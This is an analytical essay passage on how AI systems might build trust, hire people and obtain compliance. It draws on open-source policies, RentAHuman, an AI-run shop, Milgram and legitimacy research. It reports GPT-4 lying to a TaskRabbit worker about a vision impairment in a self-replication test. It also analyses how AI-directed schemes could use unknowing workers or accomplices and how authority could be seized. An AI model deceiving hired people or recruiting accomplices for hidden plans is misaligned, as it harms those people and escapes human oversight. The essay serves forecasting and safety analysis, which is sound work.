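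A few projects stopped accepting pull requests from strangers. The browser Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June, according to Shigeoka's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (2026). The note-taking app Joplin restricted them to people its maintainers already knew. In Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, one maintainer admits that experienced engineers still write good code with AI, but sees no way to let them in without letting everyone else back in too. Friedman and Resnick describe almost exactly this problem.

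Outright bans on AI remain uncommon. Chiang cites a survey site that listed 221 large or important projects in November 2026, of which 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted them under conditions such as disclosure or human review. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to one project, and finds its fixes far better than a year earlier. The pressure remains, however, because somebody still has to read the code. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) now plans to give priority to people who use the software.

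Chiang argues that such rules control volume but do little about trust, since serious attacks usually come through accounts that projects already trust. The XZ dates support this. Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by 22 April 2022, so Jia Tan would have stopped counting as new within six months under Godot's threshold.

Testing the work can reduce the need to trust its author. The curl project accepts pull requests from strangers, but nobody spends time on one until it has passed 200 automated tests. This works only for faults that tests can detect, and the XZ back door was designed to avoid detection.

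Some maintainers who refuse outsiders' AI-written code use AI themselves. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw and the project Flue turn away outside pull requests and prefer to run their own AI agents. A forecast that AI will write most open-source code by 2028 could therefore come true without anyone trusting an unknown AI agent. But people would have to trust an AI agent a great deal for it to work its way up to maintainer, as Jia Tan did, and the rules of 2026 have made that trust harder to earn.

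### Doing without a record

An actor without a record can offer collateral instead, which lets a lender recover its money even if the borrower is dishonest. A person who deposits $500 for a secured credit card can typically spend up to $500, and myFICO notes that such a card also helps to build a credit history. But collateral is little help to a borrower without assets. If the deposit guarantees good work rather than repayment of a debt, someone also has to decide when the customer may keep it.

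In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods. This takes days to arrange and works well if the buyer can judge the goods on arrival, but it can't help with a roof that leaks two winters later. Guarantees can also run out too early. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that has a one-year guarantee but that the buyer expects to last ten. Resnick and colleagues note that eBay's customers seldom used escrow, perhaps because it was too much trouble for a $13 lot of postcards.

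Insurance transfers the risk of failure to an insurer, who also wants a track record. After 300 jobs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If a failure would cost $1 million, a cautious insurer might charge up to $10,000 a job. After 3,000 jobs without a failure, that premium falls to $1,000. Insurance can let an AI system start work before it has a track record, but the early premiums may exceed the value of the work.

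A newcomer can earn trust faster through a sponsor. Choi and Peitz discuss research on reputable retailers that vouch for a less familiar producer by selling its goods. Bad goods would hurt the retailer's reputation, so it has a reason to check them, and customers can rely on that without knowing the producer. If a large bank offers an AI adviser under its own brand, millions of customers may use it in the first week. How long this takes overall depends on how cautious the bank is, since it may first run a year of trials that the public never sees.

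The last option is to buy a firm that people already trust, as Skyfall AI did three times for Steve. In Shapiro's model, a reputation is worth exactly what it cost to build, so the buyer saves time rather than money. Buying a firm works best when customers care about the product and barely notice who owns the company, and worst when they trusted a particular accountant, who may resign. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers may pass their names on to less skilled ones. Buyers can then infer less from a name, but still something.

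Most of these substitutes need money or a willing partner. They can cut a wait of years to weeks for an AI system backed by a wealthy company, but they do much less for one acting alone. Before assuming that an AI system has to build its record from nothing, a judge should therefore find out who would bear the loss if things went wrong.

### Whether all copies share one record

Human professionals build their records separately. If a surgeon completes 3,000 operations without a serious error, that is little evidence that the surgeon in the next theatre is reliable. Copies of an AI model might be able to pool their records, so that the 3,000 tasks they finish in the morning count in favour of a copy that starts work in the afternoon. If so, an AI system could earn some kinds of trust thousands of times faster than a person.

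The argument is sound for a fixed skill, such as transcribing invoices, if the copies run the same model with the same tools and instructions. It is weaker for honesty towards customers, because one owner may tell the model to offer refunds freely and another may tell the same model to find reasons to refuse them. A customer would need some assurance about the instructions as well as the model, and most companies keep their instructions private.

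With a shared record, one copy's failure also counts against the others, since one defect can affect every copy, as Zucca warned. Suppose each of 10,000 bookkeepers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief. About ten of them will steal, and the other employers can carry on as before. If 10,000 copies of one model have the same chance of sharing a flaw that makes them steal, there will usually be no thieves, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 will steal. The average number of thieves is ten in both cases, but with the copies, a single theft would be a reason to dismiss all 10,000.

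One failure can stop a whole fleet of self-driving cars. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented its cars' safety, and Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide. Customers can be more forgiving of small faults. In a second eBay experiment, with 35 pairs of lots, one or two complaints about a new seller had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay.

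If a developer replaces its model every six months, a record of five-year loans will also always describe a model ten versions old. Lenders would then have to trust the developer to maintain its standards between versions, much as shoppers trust a brand. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, finds that a firm can extend its reputation from one product to another, but in the paper's economic model this works only if the firm has a monopoly on at least one of them. A developer with close competitors might therefore find its name less useful than it hoped. It could instead keep one version unchanged for five years, but by then customers could probably buy a much better one.

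## Judging how reliably hired people carry out instructions

Even an AI system with a trusted name and plenty of money can't carry a parcel upstairs without a suitable robot. If it doesn't control one, it needs an intermediary, meaning a human who carries out a task for it, knowingly or not. It must then decide how far to trust people it will never meet, just as its customers must decide how far to trust it.

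Economists call this the principal-agent problem. They use "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, which is broader than the legal meaning, so "employer" and "worker" are clearer here. One part of the problem is hidden action, where the employer can't watch the work. A courier sent to check whether a shop is open may have stayed at home and guessed. The other part is hidden information, where the worker knows something the employer doesn't, such as that his driving licence expired in May. Human employers have both problems too, but they can visit the worker unannounced.

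An employer with no body has to check work without inspecting it in person. A photograph of a painted fence costs little, but it may show last year's paint or the neighbour's fence, and anyone can now generate a convincing picture. A sensor such as an electronic lock keeps a record that is harder to fake, but it measures only one thing, and somebody has to install it. A second worker can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but this adds another wage, and two workers who know each other can agree to give the same false account.

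### When honesty pays

Let *g* be what a worker gains by cheating, and *q* the chance that the employer detects it and dismisses the worker. Let *V* be the value to the worker of keeping the job, compared with the next best option. An honest worker keeps *V*. A cheat gets *g* and, on average, keeps (1 − *q*)*V*. Honesty therefore pays if *V* is at least *g* + (1 − *q*)*V*, which simplifies to

*qV* ≥ *g*

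If a worker can gain $200 by cheating and the employer catches one cheat in four, *V* must be at least $800 to deter cheating. The employer can raise *V* by paying more, or it can check more often. If it caught half the cheats, a *V* of $400 would be enough. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used a similar idea in 1984 to explain why firms might pay more than the going wage.

One-off jobs are harder, because *V* is close to zero. If the employer holds back the wage, *w*, until it has checked the work, the condition becomes *q*(*V* + *w*) ≥ *g*. If an errand pays $40 and faking it saves the worker $30 of time and petrol, the employer has to catch at least three in four fakes.

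If the employer also mistakenly dismisses honest workers with probability *f*, honesty protects them less, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*V* ≥ *g*. In the first example, a 5% rate of false accusations raises the necessary *V* from $800 to $1,000. An AI system that often misreads photographs would therefore have to pay workers more to keep them honest.

The model describes people who weigh the odds before they act. Most workers probably do a reasonable job without doing this, and a few steal even when the likely losses far outweigh the gains. The model also leaves out workers who follow instructions because they accept the employer's authority.

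### Ten steps in a row

Honest workers also fail, for example when a van breaks down or instructions are unclear. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Checking each step helps a great deal if the employer can retry the ones that fail. With perfect checks and one independent retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time. If each attempt takes a day, retries add an average of only about one day to the ten.

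The table shows how much of that improvement depends on the assumptions.

| Ten steps, each 90% reliable at the first attempt | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 35% |
| Perfect checks and one independent retry | 90% |
| The same, but checks miss half the failures | 57% |
| Perfect checks, but half the failures have a cause that also defeats the retry | 57% |
| Perfect checks, but two of the steps allow no second attempt | 75% |

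A retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt. If an AI system sends a worker to the wrong address, a more careful worker will go to the wrong address too. Some steps allow only one attempt, because a failure can break the only prototype or alarm the person the worker was meant to persuade. Small failure rates also compound over a long plan. If a plan has 100 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 37% of the time.

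Checks on hired people can fail because the employer's own records are wrong. The startup Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send orders to an AI agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that Vendo was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once. An AI system that supervises a thousand workers would need much better records, though more capable models will probably keep them.

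### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known early case of an AI system using a hired person dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one trial, GPT-4 needed the answer to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

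People helped GPT-4 more than most retellings suggest. It could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the pages to it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the fuller account that the testers published later and concluded that people had given the model considerably more direction and hints than OpenAI's report had mentioned. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at copying itself without further training.

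The trial is good evidence that a worker may do a small job for a customer who lies about being human. It is weak evidence about harder jobs, because a CAPTCHA takes seconds, the website would almost certainly have caught a wrong answer immediately, and the worker had no obvious reason to cheat. GPT-4 needed a researcher's help, but it is far behind the models of 2026, so the trial is also weak evidence of what AI agents need now.

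### RentAHuman

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when a job is complete. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions tasks such as checking whether a shop's address exists or holding up a street sign for a photo.

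By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform, but that figure doesn't show how many did any work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the site in February, when it had about 539,000 registered workers. Its homepage displayed the figure 12,049, which counted the places for workers in all past listings. Even if a different person had filled each place and finished the job, only about 2% of those registered would have worked.

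*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the most careful count of listings. On 31 May, searches of RentAHuman and a competitor returned 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. A cancellation doesn't prove that a worker failed, since the requester may have changed their mind. The study also didn't observe whether anyone submitted work or got paid. There seems to be no public figure for completed tasks, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate for the chain above.

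Most of the customers also appear to be human. After removing adverts and other entries that weren't tasks, YeckehZaare had 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an AI agent or bot. The labels are unreliable because users or the platform assign them and nobody verifies them. Mehta and Deshkumar had traced 99 of 303 listings to software connections instead of the website, but a person can write a listing and have software post it. Two competitors had almost no business. One went from a single listing in May to none in August, and the other from none to four.

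Requesters also try to deal with hidden action by asking for proof that the task was done. They asked for a written confirmation in about 58% of listings, a photo in 37%, a video in 27% and proof of location in 11%. A written confirmation is often only the worker's own word, so the most common check may also be among the weakest. Photos were requested more often in listings with an agent or bot label than in those with a human label (57% against 35%), and proof of location less often (3% against 12%). But the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the differences as unconfirmed.

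Accounts from individual workers are discouraging but early. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days that February. In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes mentions a $40 parcel collection that drew 30 applicants and still wasn't complete. If that is right, the problem was not a lack of willing people. Hundreds of thousands of sign-ups are good support for a forecast that an AI agent could find somebody to photograph a building next week, but poor support for one that needs fifty strangers to do skilled work in the right order.

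### Andon Market

Luna, the AI agent at Andon Market, has long-term staff, who should be more reliable because they have jobs to lose. Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card and a $100,000 budget and told it to open a profitable shop. SFist (2026) reports that the company's founders signed the three-year lease and helped with permits. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, reports that Luna interviewed 20 candidates by phone and that Andon Labs staff did the shop work at first.

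| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the shop | Signed the lease |
| Permits | Handled some, with difficulty | Helped with the rest |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose them | Became their legal employer and paid them |
| Daily work | Set prices, ordered stock and gave instructions | Filled in before the first hires started |
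| First dismissal | Recommended it after prompting | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post from about 13 days after the shop opened, Luna wrote that it would be responsible if the shop failed. But Andon Labs signed the lease, so the landlord would hold the company responsible.

Luna's early mistakes were mostly managerial. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. It also didn't tell applicants up front that their boss would be an AI system, so the employer was the side with hidden information. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large unnecessary orders.

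The dismissal in August reveals more about control. Luna had written a handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the handbook and kept forgiving the lateness. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was the right fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting.

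The company described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human, which overstates Luna's role. People raised the question and pushed for an answer. Stan (2026) points out in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that people also reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had suggested giving the news in a conversation, which meant a person would have to do it.

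The lateness was known, and Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but it had never dismissed the worker. In the no-cheating condition, *q* depends on the employer acting on what it detects, so cameras alone don't raise it. An employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". An easy job has a high *V*, but that makes workers careful only if they think they could lose the job. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, reports that the worker who left had also abandoned their post and charged snacks to the store's card.

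This weakness may not last. When Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, it found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the worker, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Petersson worries that developers are training models to be more ruthless. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some staff found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

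Workers also did better by ignoring some of Luna's instructions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that when Luna sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes stayed where he was because leaving would have left the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still considered Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Willison notes that at a café Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When Mona then suggested using the high-speed oven, the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

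A forecaster who counts every departure from instructions as a failure will therefore underestimate what hired people can do for an AI system. The staff in Stockholm and San Francisco supplied knowledge that the AI agents lacked. But someone who understands a job well enough to correct the instructions can also recognize when the job is wrong and refuse to do it.

By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. The shop shows that an AI agent backed by a company can recruit people and keep a small business open for months. We don't know how the staff would have behaved without that company, because they had guaranteed pay and a human employer who could step in.

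### Unknowing workers and accomplices

The clerk at Andon Market has nothing to hide, but if an AI system hired people for something unlawful, they could also report it to the police. How likely they are to do so depends mainly on what they know. A driver who delivers a sealed box sees only a harmless part of the job and has little to report. Some people in that position may think the front organisation they work for is an ordinary firm. An accomplice who knows the purpose can report it, demand more money or tell a friend.

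With accomplices, the risk grows quickly with numbers. If each of 20 has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If each accomplice has a 5% chance of reporting the plan, the chance of at least one report is 23% with five accomplices, 64% with 20, and over 99% with a hundred. If the 5% applies to each year instead of to the whole plan, 20 accomplices over three years give a 95% chance of at least one report. A report still has to reach someone who believes it and acts in time. If each report has a one-half chance of doing so, the 64% falls to 40%. Reports are also unlikely to be independent, because one arrest or one unpaid wage can change everybody's mind in the same week.

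People who see only fragments of a plan are much less likely to report anything. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of 20 people would report is only 2%. But dividing the work adds steps, each of which can fail. Workers also can't correct mistakes when they don't know what the work is for. The café staff could warn Mona about the eggs only because they knew the eggs were for a kitchen without a stove. Every fragment also leaves messages and payments that investigators can piece together afterwards, even if no worker understood the plan.

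### North Korea's remote workers

Human organisations have already directed strangers from a distance, and prosecutors have described the results in court. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for its government. These workers are in many ways like a capable AI system without institutional standing. They can do the job, but no American employer would knowingly hire them, and they need somebody in the United States to receive their work laptops.

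According to the US Justice Department, someone approached Christina Chapman of Arizona online in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of their company. From October 2020 to October 2023, she helped overseas workers get and keep jobs by keeping their employers' laptops in her home, so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. The workers also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, but mostly failed.

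She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay about $177,000. If that was roughly her share, the scheme paid a knowing accomplice about 1% of its revenue for three years of work. In another case, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man, let a person in China work under his name. At least 13 companies paid nearly $1 million in salary for work that Vong did not do.

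These schemes lasted partly because the employers got the work they paid for, and a company that receives working code on time has little reason to check who wrote it. Misconduct that shows up on a computer is easier to catch. In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 noticed suspicious activity on a new engineer's laptop and contained it within about half an hour.

Relying on one accomplice meant fewer people who might talk, but it also put much of the evidence in one place. When the FBI searched Chapman's home in October 2023, agents found more than 90 laptops, with notes matching them to companies and identities. Chapman was also willing to do some illegal tasks but reluctant to do others, so a planner could not assume she was equally reliable for all of them. In messages that prosecutors quoted, she asked her contacts to find someone else to complete employment forms because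 she could go to federal prison for falsifying them, but she went on helping in other ways.

AI has made the skilled part of this fraud easier, but it has not removed the need for people like Chapman. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers who could barely program or write professional English had used its model Claude to pass interviews and do the work.

### Saboteurs recruited online

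Unlike remote office work, sabotage requires recruits to do something dangerous in person, usually once. On 20 March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Dylan Earl, then 20 and living in Leicestershire, had organised the attack for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after making contact through Telegram. Wagner needed no agent of its own at the scene.

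It had poor control over the details. The contact complained afterwards that Earl had acted without approval and that better coordination would have done more damage. One of the men had filmed the fire on a phone. Police arrested Earl the following month, before he could carry out further plans against a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, and found his messages with the contact. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

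The same trial shows why a 5% chance of reporting is only a guess. The jury convicted one man of knowing about the Mayfair plan and failing to tell the police. It cleared the man accused of driving the group to the warehouse, who had denied knowing what they intended.

A court in Lublin, Poland, convicted 14 people in December 2023 of working for Russian intelligence. Handlers had recruited many of them through Telegram, first for small paid jobs such as putting up posters. Some later placed cameras beside railways that carried aid to Ukraine. Prosecutors said the group had also planned to derail trains, but police arrested its members first. The recruits were therefore fairly reliable at the smaller tasks, but there is no way to know how many would have gone through with derailing a train.

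Court records overstate how likely these schemes are to be exposed, because undiscovered schemes never reach court. They do show that remote direction can produce a fire or three years of fraudulent salaries. The handlers in these cases were human, and an AI system might give clearer instructions and follow up every message. But it would still have to choose from people willing to burn down a stranger's warehouse for money, and most careful people have better options.

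## Judging whether people will comply: legitimacy, payment and force

Some plans need thousands of people to keep following instructions, including people who would rather not. Wagner could pay a few men to burn down a warehouse in Leyton, but it could not have made the people of Leyton pay it taxes. People may comply because they think whoever gives the orders has a right to, because they want the money, or because they fear what will happen if they refuse. Most institutions rely on a mixture of these motives.

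### What each ground costs

Suppose a town council wants 100,000 residents to follow a rule that costs each of them $100 a year. Paying them all to comply would cost $10 million a year. If the council threatens a $1,000 fine, it has to check about a tenth of the residents each year to make disobedience unprofitable, which costs $500,000 at $50 a check. Force is cheaper here because payments would go to everyone who complies, while a threat that works costs little to enforce. But force becomes very expensive if half the town refuses to pay the fines in the same month.

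If most residents accept that the council is entitled to make the rule, the council needs few checks and no payments. But it has to earn that acceptance, for example by holding elections, hearing complaints and giving up some rules it would have liked. It can lose acceptance of all its rules at once, for example after a bribery scandal.

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that self-interest and habit are too unreliable to support a ruler for long, so rulers also encourage a belief in their right to rule. He distinguished three types of legitimate authority. Under traditional authority, people obey a king because their parents obeyed his father. Under charismatic authority, they follow a prophet or a war hero whom they consider extraordinary. Under legal-rational authority, they obey whoever holds an office under accepted rules, such as a tax inspector,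 whatever they think of the person.

An AI system can borrow legal-rational authority most easily, because the office matters more than the person in it. Drivers already pay fines that begin with a camera and a computer, because they accept the authority of the police behind the fines. An AI system acting for itself has neither an office nor a tradition to give it authority. It might attract followers by charisma, but Weber thought charismatic leaders had to keep producing successes or lose their followers.

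### Whether fair treatment causes obedience

The American psychologist Tom Tyler gathered the best-known evidence that legitimacy affects behaviour. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), researchers interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later, about everyday offences such as speeding and littering. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their view of legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than their fear of getting caught did. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly, for instance by letting them give their side, than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

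This evidence is correlational, and Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law. A strict upbringing might lead someone both to trust the police and to drive slowly. People who often break the law may also be treated more roughly because of it. Tyler also relied on people's own accounts of their offences.

Experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to use either the usual brief routine or a more polite script that explained the reasons for the test. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only about one in eight returned the questionnaire. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tested a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction fell.

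David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) measured crime itself, at 120 crime hot spots in three American cities. Where officers had received intensive training in fair procedure, crime fell by 14% relative to the other hot spots. But residents did not rate those officers as significantly more legitimate, so the training may have worked in some other way. A forecaster can reasonably assume that unfair treatment makes orders harder to enforce, but can't work out how much harder from Tyler's correlations.

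### Why guards obey

A ruler who relies on force needs guards, and no ruler can personally overpower a hundred of them. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu argues that a law has no force by itself and changes behaviour by changing what people expect one another to do. On this account, a guard arrests a rebel because he expects the other guards to arrest him if he refuses, and they would do so for the same reason.

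Suppose a ruler has 100 guards, and his chance of surviving a revolt equals the share of them who obey. A guard who obeys gains 10 if the ruler survives but loses 40 if the ruler falls, because the rebels punish loyalists. A guard who refuses loses 50 if the ruler survives, and nothing if he falls. If a guard expects a share *p* of the guards to obey, obeying is the better choice when

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) ≥ −50*p*

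which simplifies to *p* ≥ 0.4. If each guard expects more than 40 of the hundred to obey, they all obey, and if each expects fewer, they all refuse. The guards, their wages and the ruler are the same in both cases. Doubling the reward for loyalty to 20 lowers the threshold only to about 36%, because a ruler who has fallen pays nobody.

This is why authority is hard to create alone. Soldiers will not obey a stranger who walks into their barracks and claims command, even if every one of them would secretly prefer her, because each expects the others to ignore her. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coup leaders try to capture the broadcasting station early because a broadcast lets each soldier know that all the others have heard the same claim. An AI system could produce many such announcements, but so could its opponents, and soldiers who know this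 have less reason to think their comrades believe any of them.

It is also why authority can collapse quickly. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest on live television, and people began to boo. Everyone watching now knew that everyone else had heard the booing. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter, and on Christmas Day a firing squad shot him.

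Legitimacy helps predict whom people will expect one another to obey, which Basu's theory doesn't do. An election result or a constitution leads everyone to the same guess about whom the others will follow, much as Searle's line of stones remains a boundary as long as people treat it as one. A newcomer who has more guns than the elected president but no such signal has to give thousands of people another reason to change their minds on the same day.

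### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would obey someone who could not punish them. At Yale, he told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. In the first version he published, 26 of 40 men continued to the end. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Milgram stressing that the men were following "an authority who has no special powers to enforce his commands".

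Milgram then varied the situation. The table gives results from his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Who gave the orders, and where | Volunteers | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter, in the room at Yale | 40 | 65% |
| The experimenter, in a shabby office in Bridgeport with no visible link to Yale | 40 | 47.5% |
| The experimenter, by telephone | 40 | About a fifth |
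| An ordinary man, apparently another volunteer | 20 | 20% |
| The experimenter, after two fellow "teachers" had refused | 40 | 10% |
| Two experimenters who disagreed about whether to continue | 20 | 0% |

The telephone result is the most relevant to an AI system, which usually gives its orders from a distance. Some volunteers told the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. Yale's name seems to have mattered less, since with 40 men in each group the drop to 47.5% could easily be chance. The 20% obedience rate when an ordinary man gave the orders comes from only four people out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The result with two refusing teachers fits Basu's account well, because they showed the volunteer that he could disobey and would not be alone.

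The often-quoted 65% does not describe obedience in general. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* points out that only some of Milgram's 24 conditions produced a clear majority who gave every shock. Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 21 conditions in 2014 and found an overall rate of about 44%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, and argues that he reported his results selectively. The psychologist Gina Perry found in his archives that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real, and that the doubters were more likely to continue.

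Researchers also disagree about why people continued. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, the experimenter had four set phrases for reluctant volunteers. Only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order, and nobody who heard it continued. If volunteers continued because they believed in the research, the experiments are evidence for the power of a respected purpose more than for the power of commands. An AI system could appeal to such a purpose when giving orders for a hospital, but would have to invent one when giving orders for itself.

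### Small payments, fines and votes

Money can weaken people's existing willingness to comply. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini called their paper *A Fine Is a Price* because parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare. Parents may also have feared a worse consequence, and learnt from the fine that there wouldn't be one.

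In a second paper, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they gave 160 students a 50-question test. All received 60 shekels for attending, and some also earned money for each right answer.

| Payment per right answer | Average number right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

Teenagers who collected for charity door to door behaved similarly. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels. Pairs paid a sum equal to 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those paid 10% collected 219, still less than the volunteers. These results apply to tasks that people would do reasonably well for nothing. Few people would photograph a stranger's fence for nothing, so an AI system that pays for errands like this has little unpaid help to lose. But if it started paying food bank volunteers a few cents a parcel, it might do considerably worse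 than if it had only asked for their help.

How a rule is adopted can also affect whether people comply with it. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had students play a game in which each did best by cheating a partner who cooperated. After ten rounds, groups of four voted on whether to fine anyone who did this. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and made the choice itself. Some groups got a fine they had voted for, and others got an identical fine from the computer. In the first round afterwards, about 72% of players cooperated under the chosen fine and about 50% under the imposed one.

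People who vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with. The random override let the experimenters compare people who had voted the same way, and a gap in cooperation remained. The vote may have worked partly by showing players that their partners intended to cooperate. An AI system could in principle hold a vote as easily as a council could, and its rules might then be easier to enforce, provided people believed it would accept losing.

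### When the instructions come from an AI system

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* tests whether people follow a machine's rule. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins that disappeared at one a second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep what was left, but a rule told them to wait for a sign to change, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. When ChatGPT had supposedly chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when another participant had.

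Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant (3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this did not reduce compliance overall. They were more willing to follow the rule if they thought that others followed it and would disapprove of breaking it, as Basu's theory would suggest. But $1.20 is a small sacrifice. The researchers had also written the instructions and were paying everyone, so some participants may have been obeying the researchers, regardless of who had supposedly chosen the rule.

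Pay cuts are a harder test of compliance. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues hired 382 people to make iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft. The workers played three ten-minute rounds, and after each one a manager rated them and set their pay at 0, 20 or 50 cents.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect compared with a human manager |
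|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | |
| AI system that followed explicit rules | 18 cents | No clear loss of motivation or sense of fairness |
| AI system trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated |

People seem to take a poor rating less personally when it comes from software, so an AI manager can be harsh up to a point, though the harsher system did provoke a reaction. Dong and colleagues also prevented the workers from talking to one another, and the whole job took about 40 minutes. In a real warehouse, staff would compare payslips by the end of the week, and a shared complaint is much more dangerous to a manager than the same complaint held by each worker alone.

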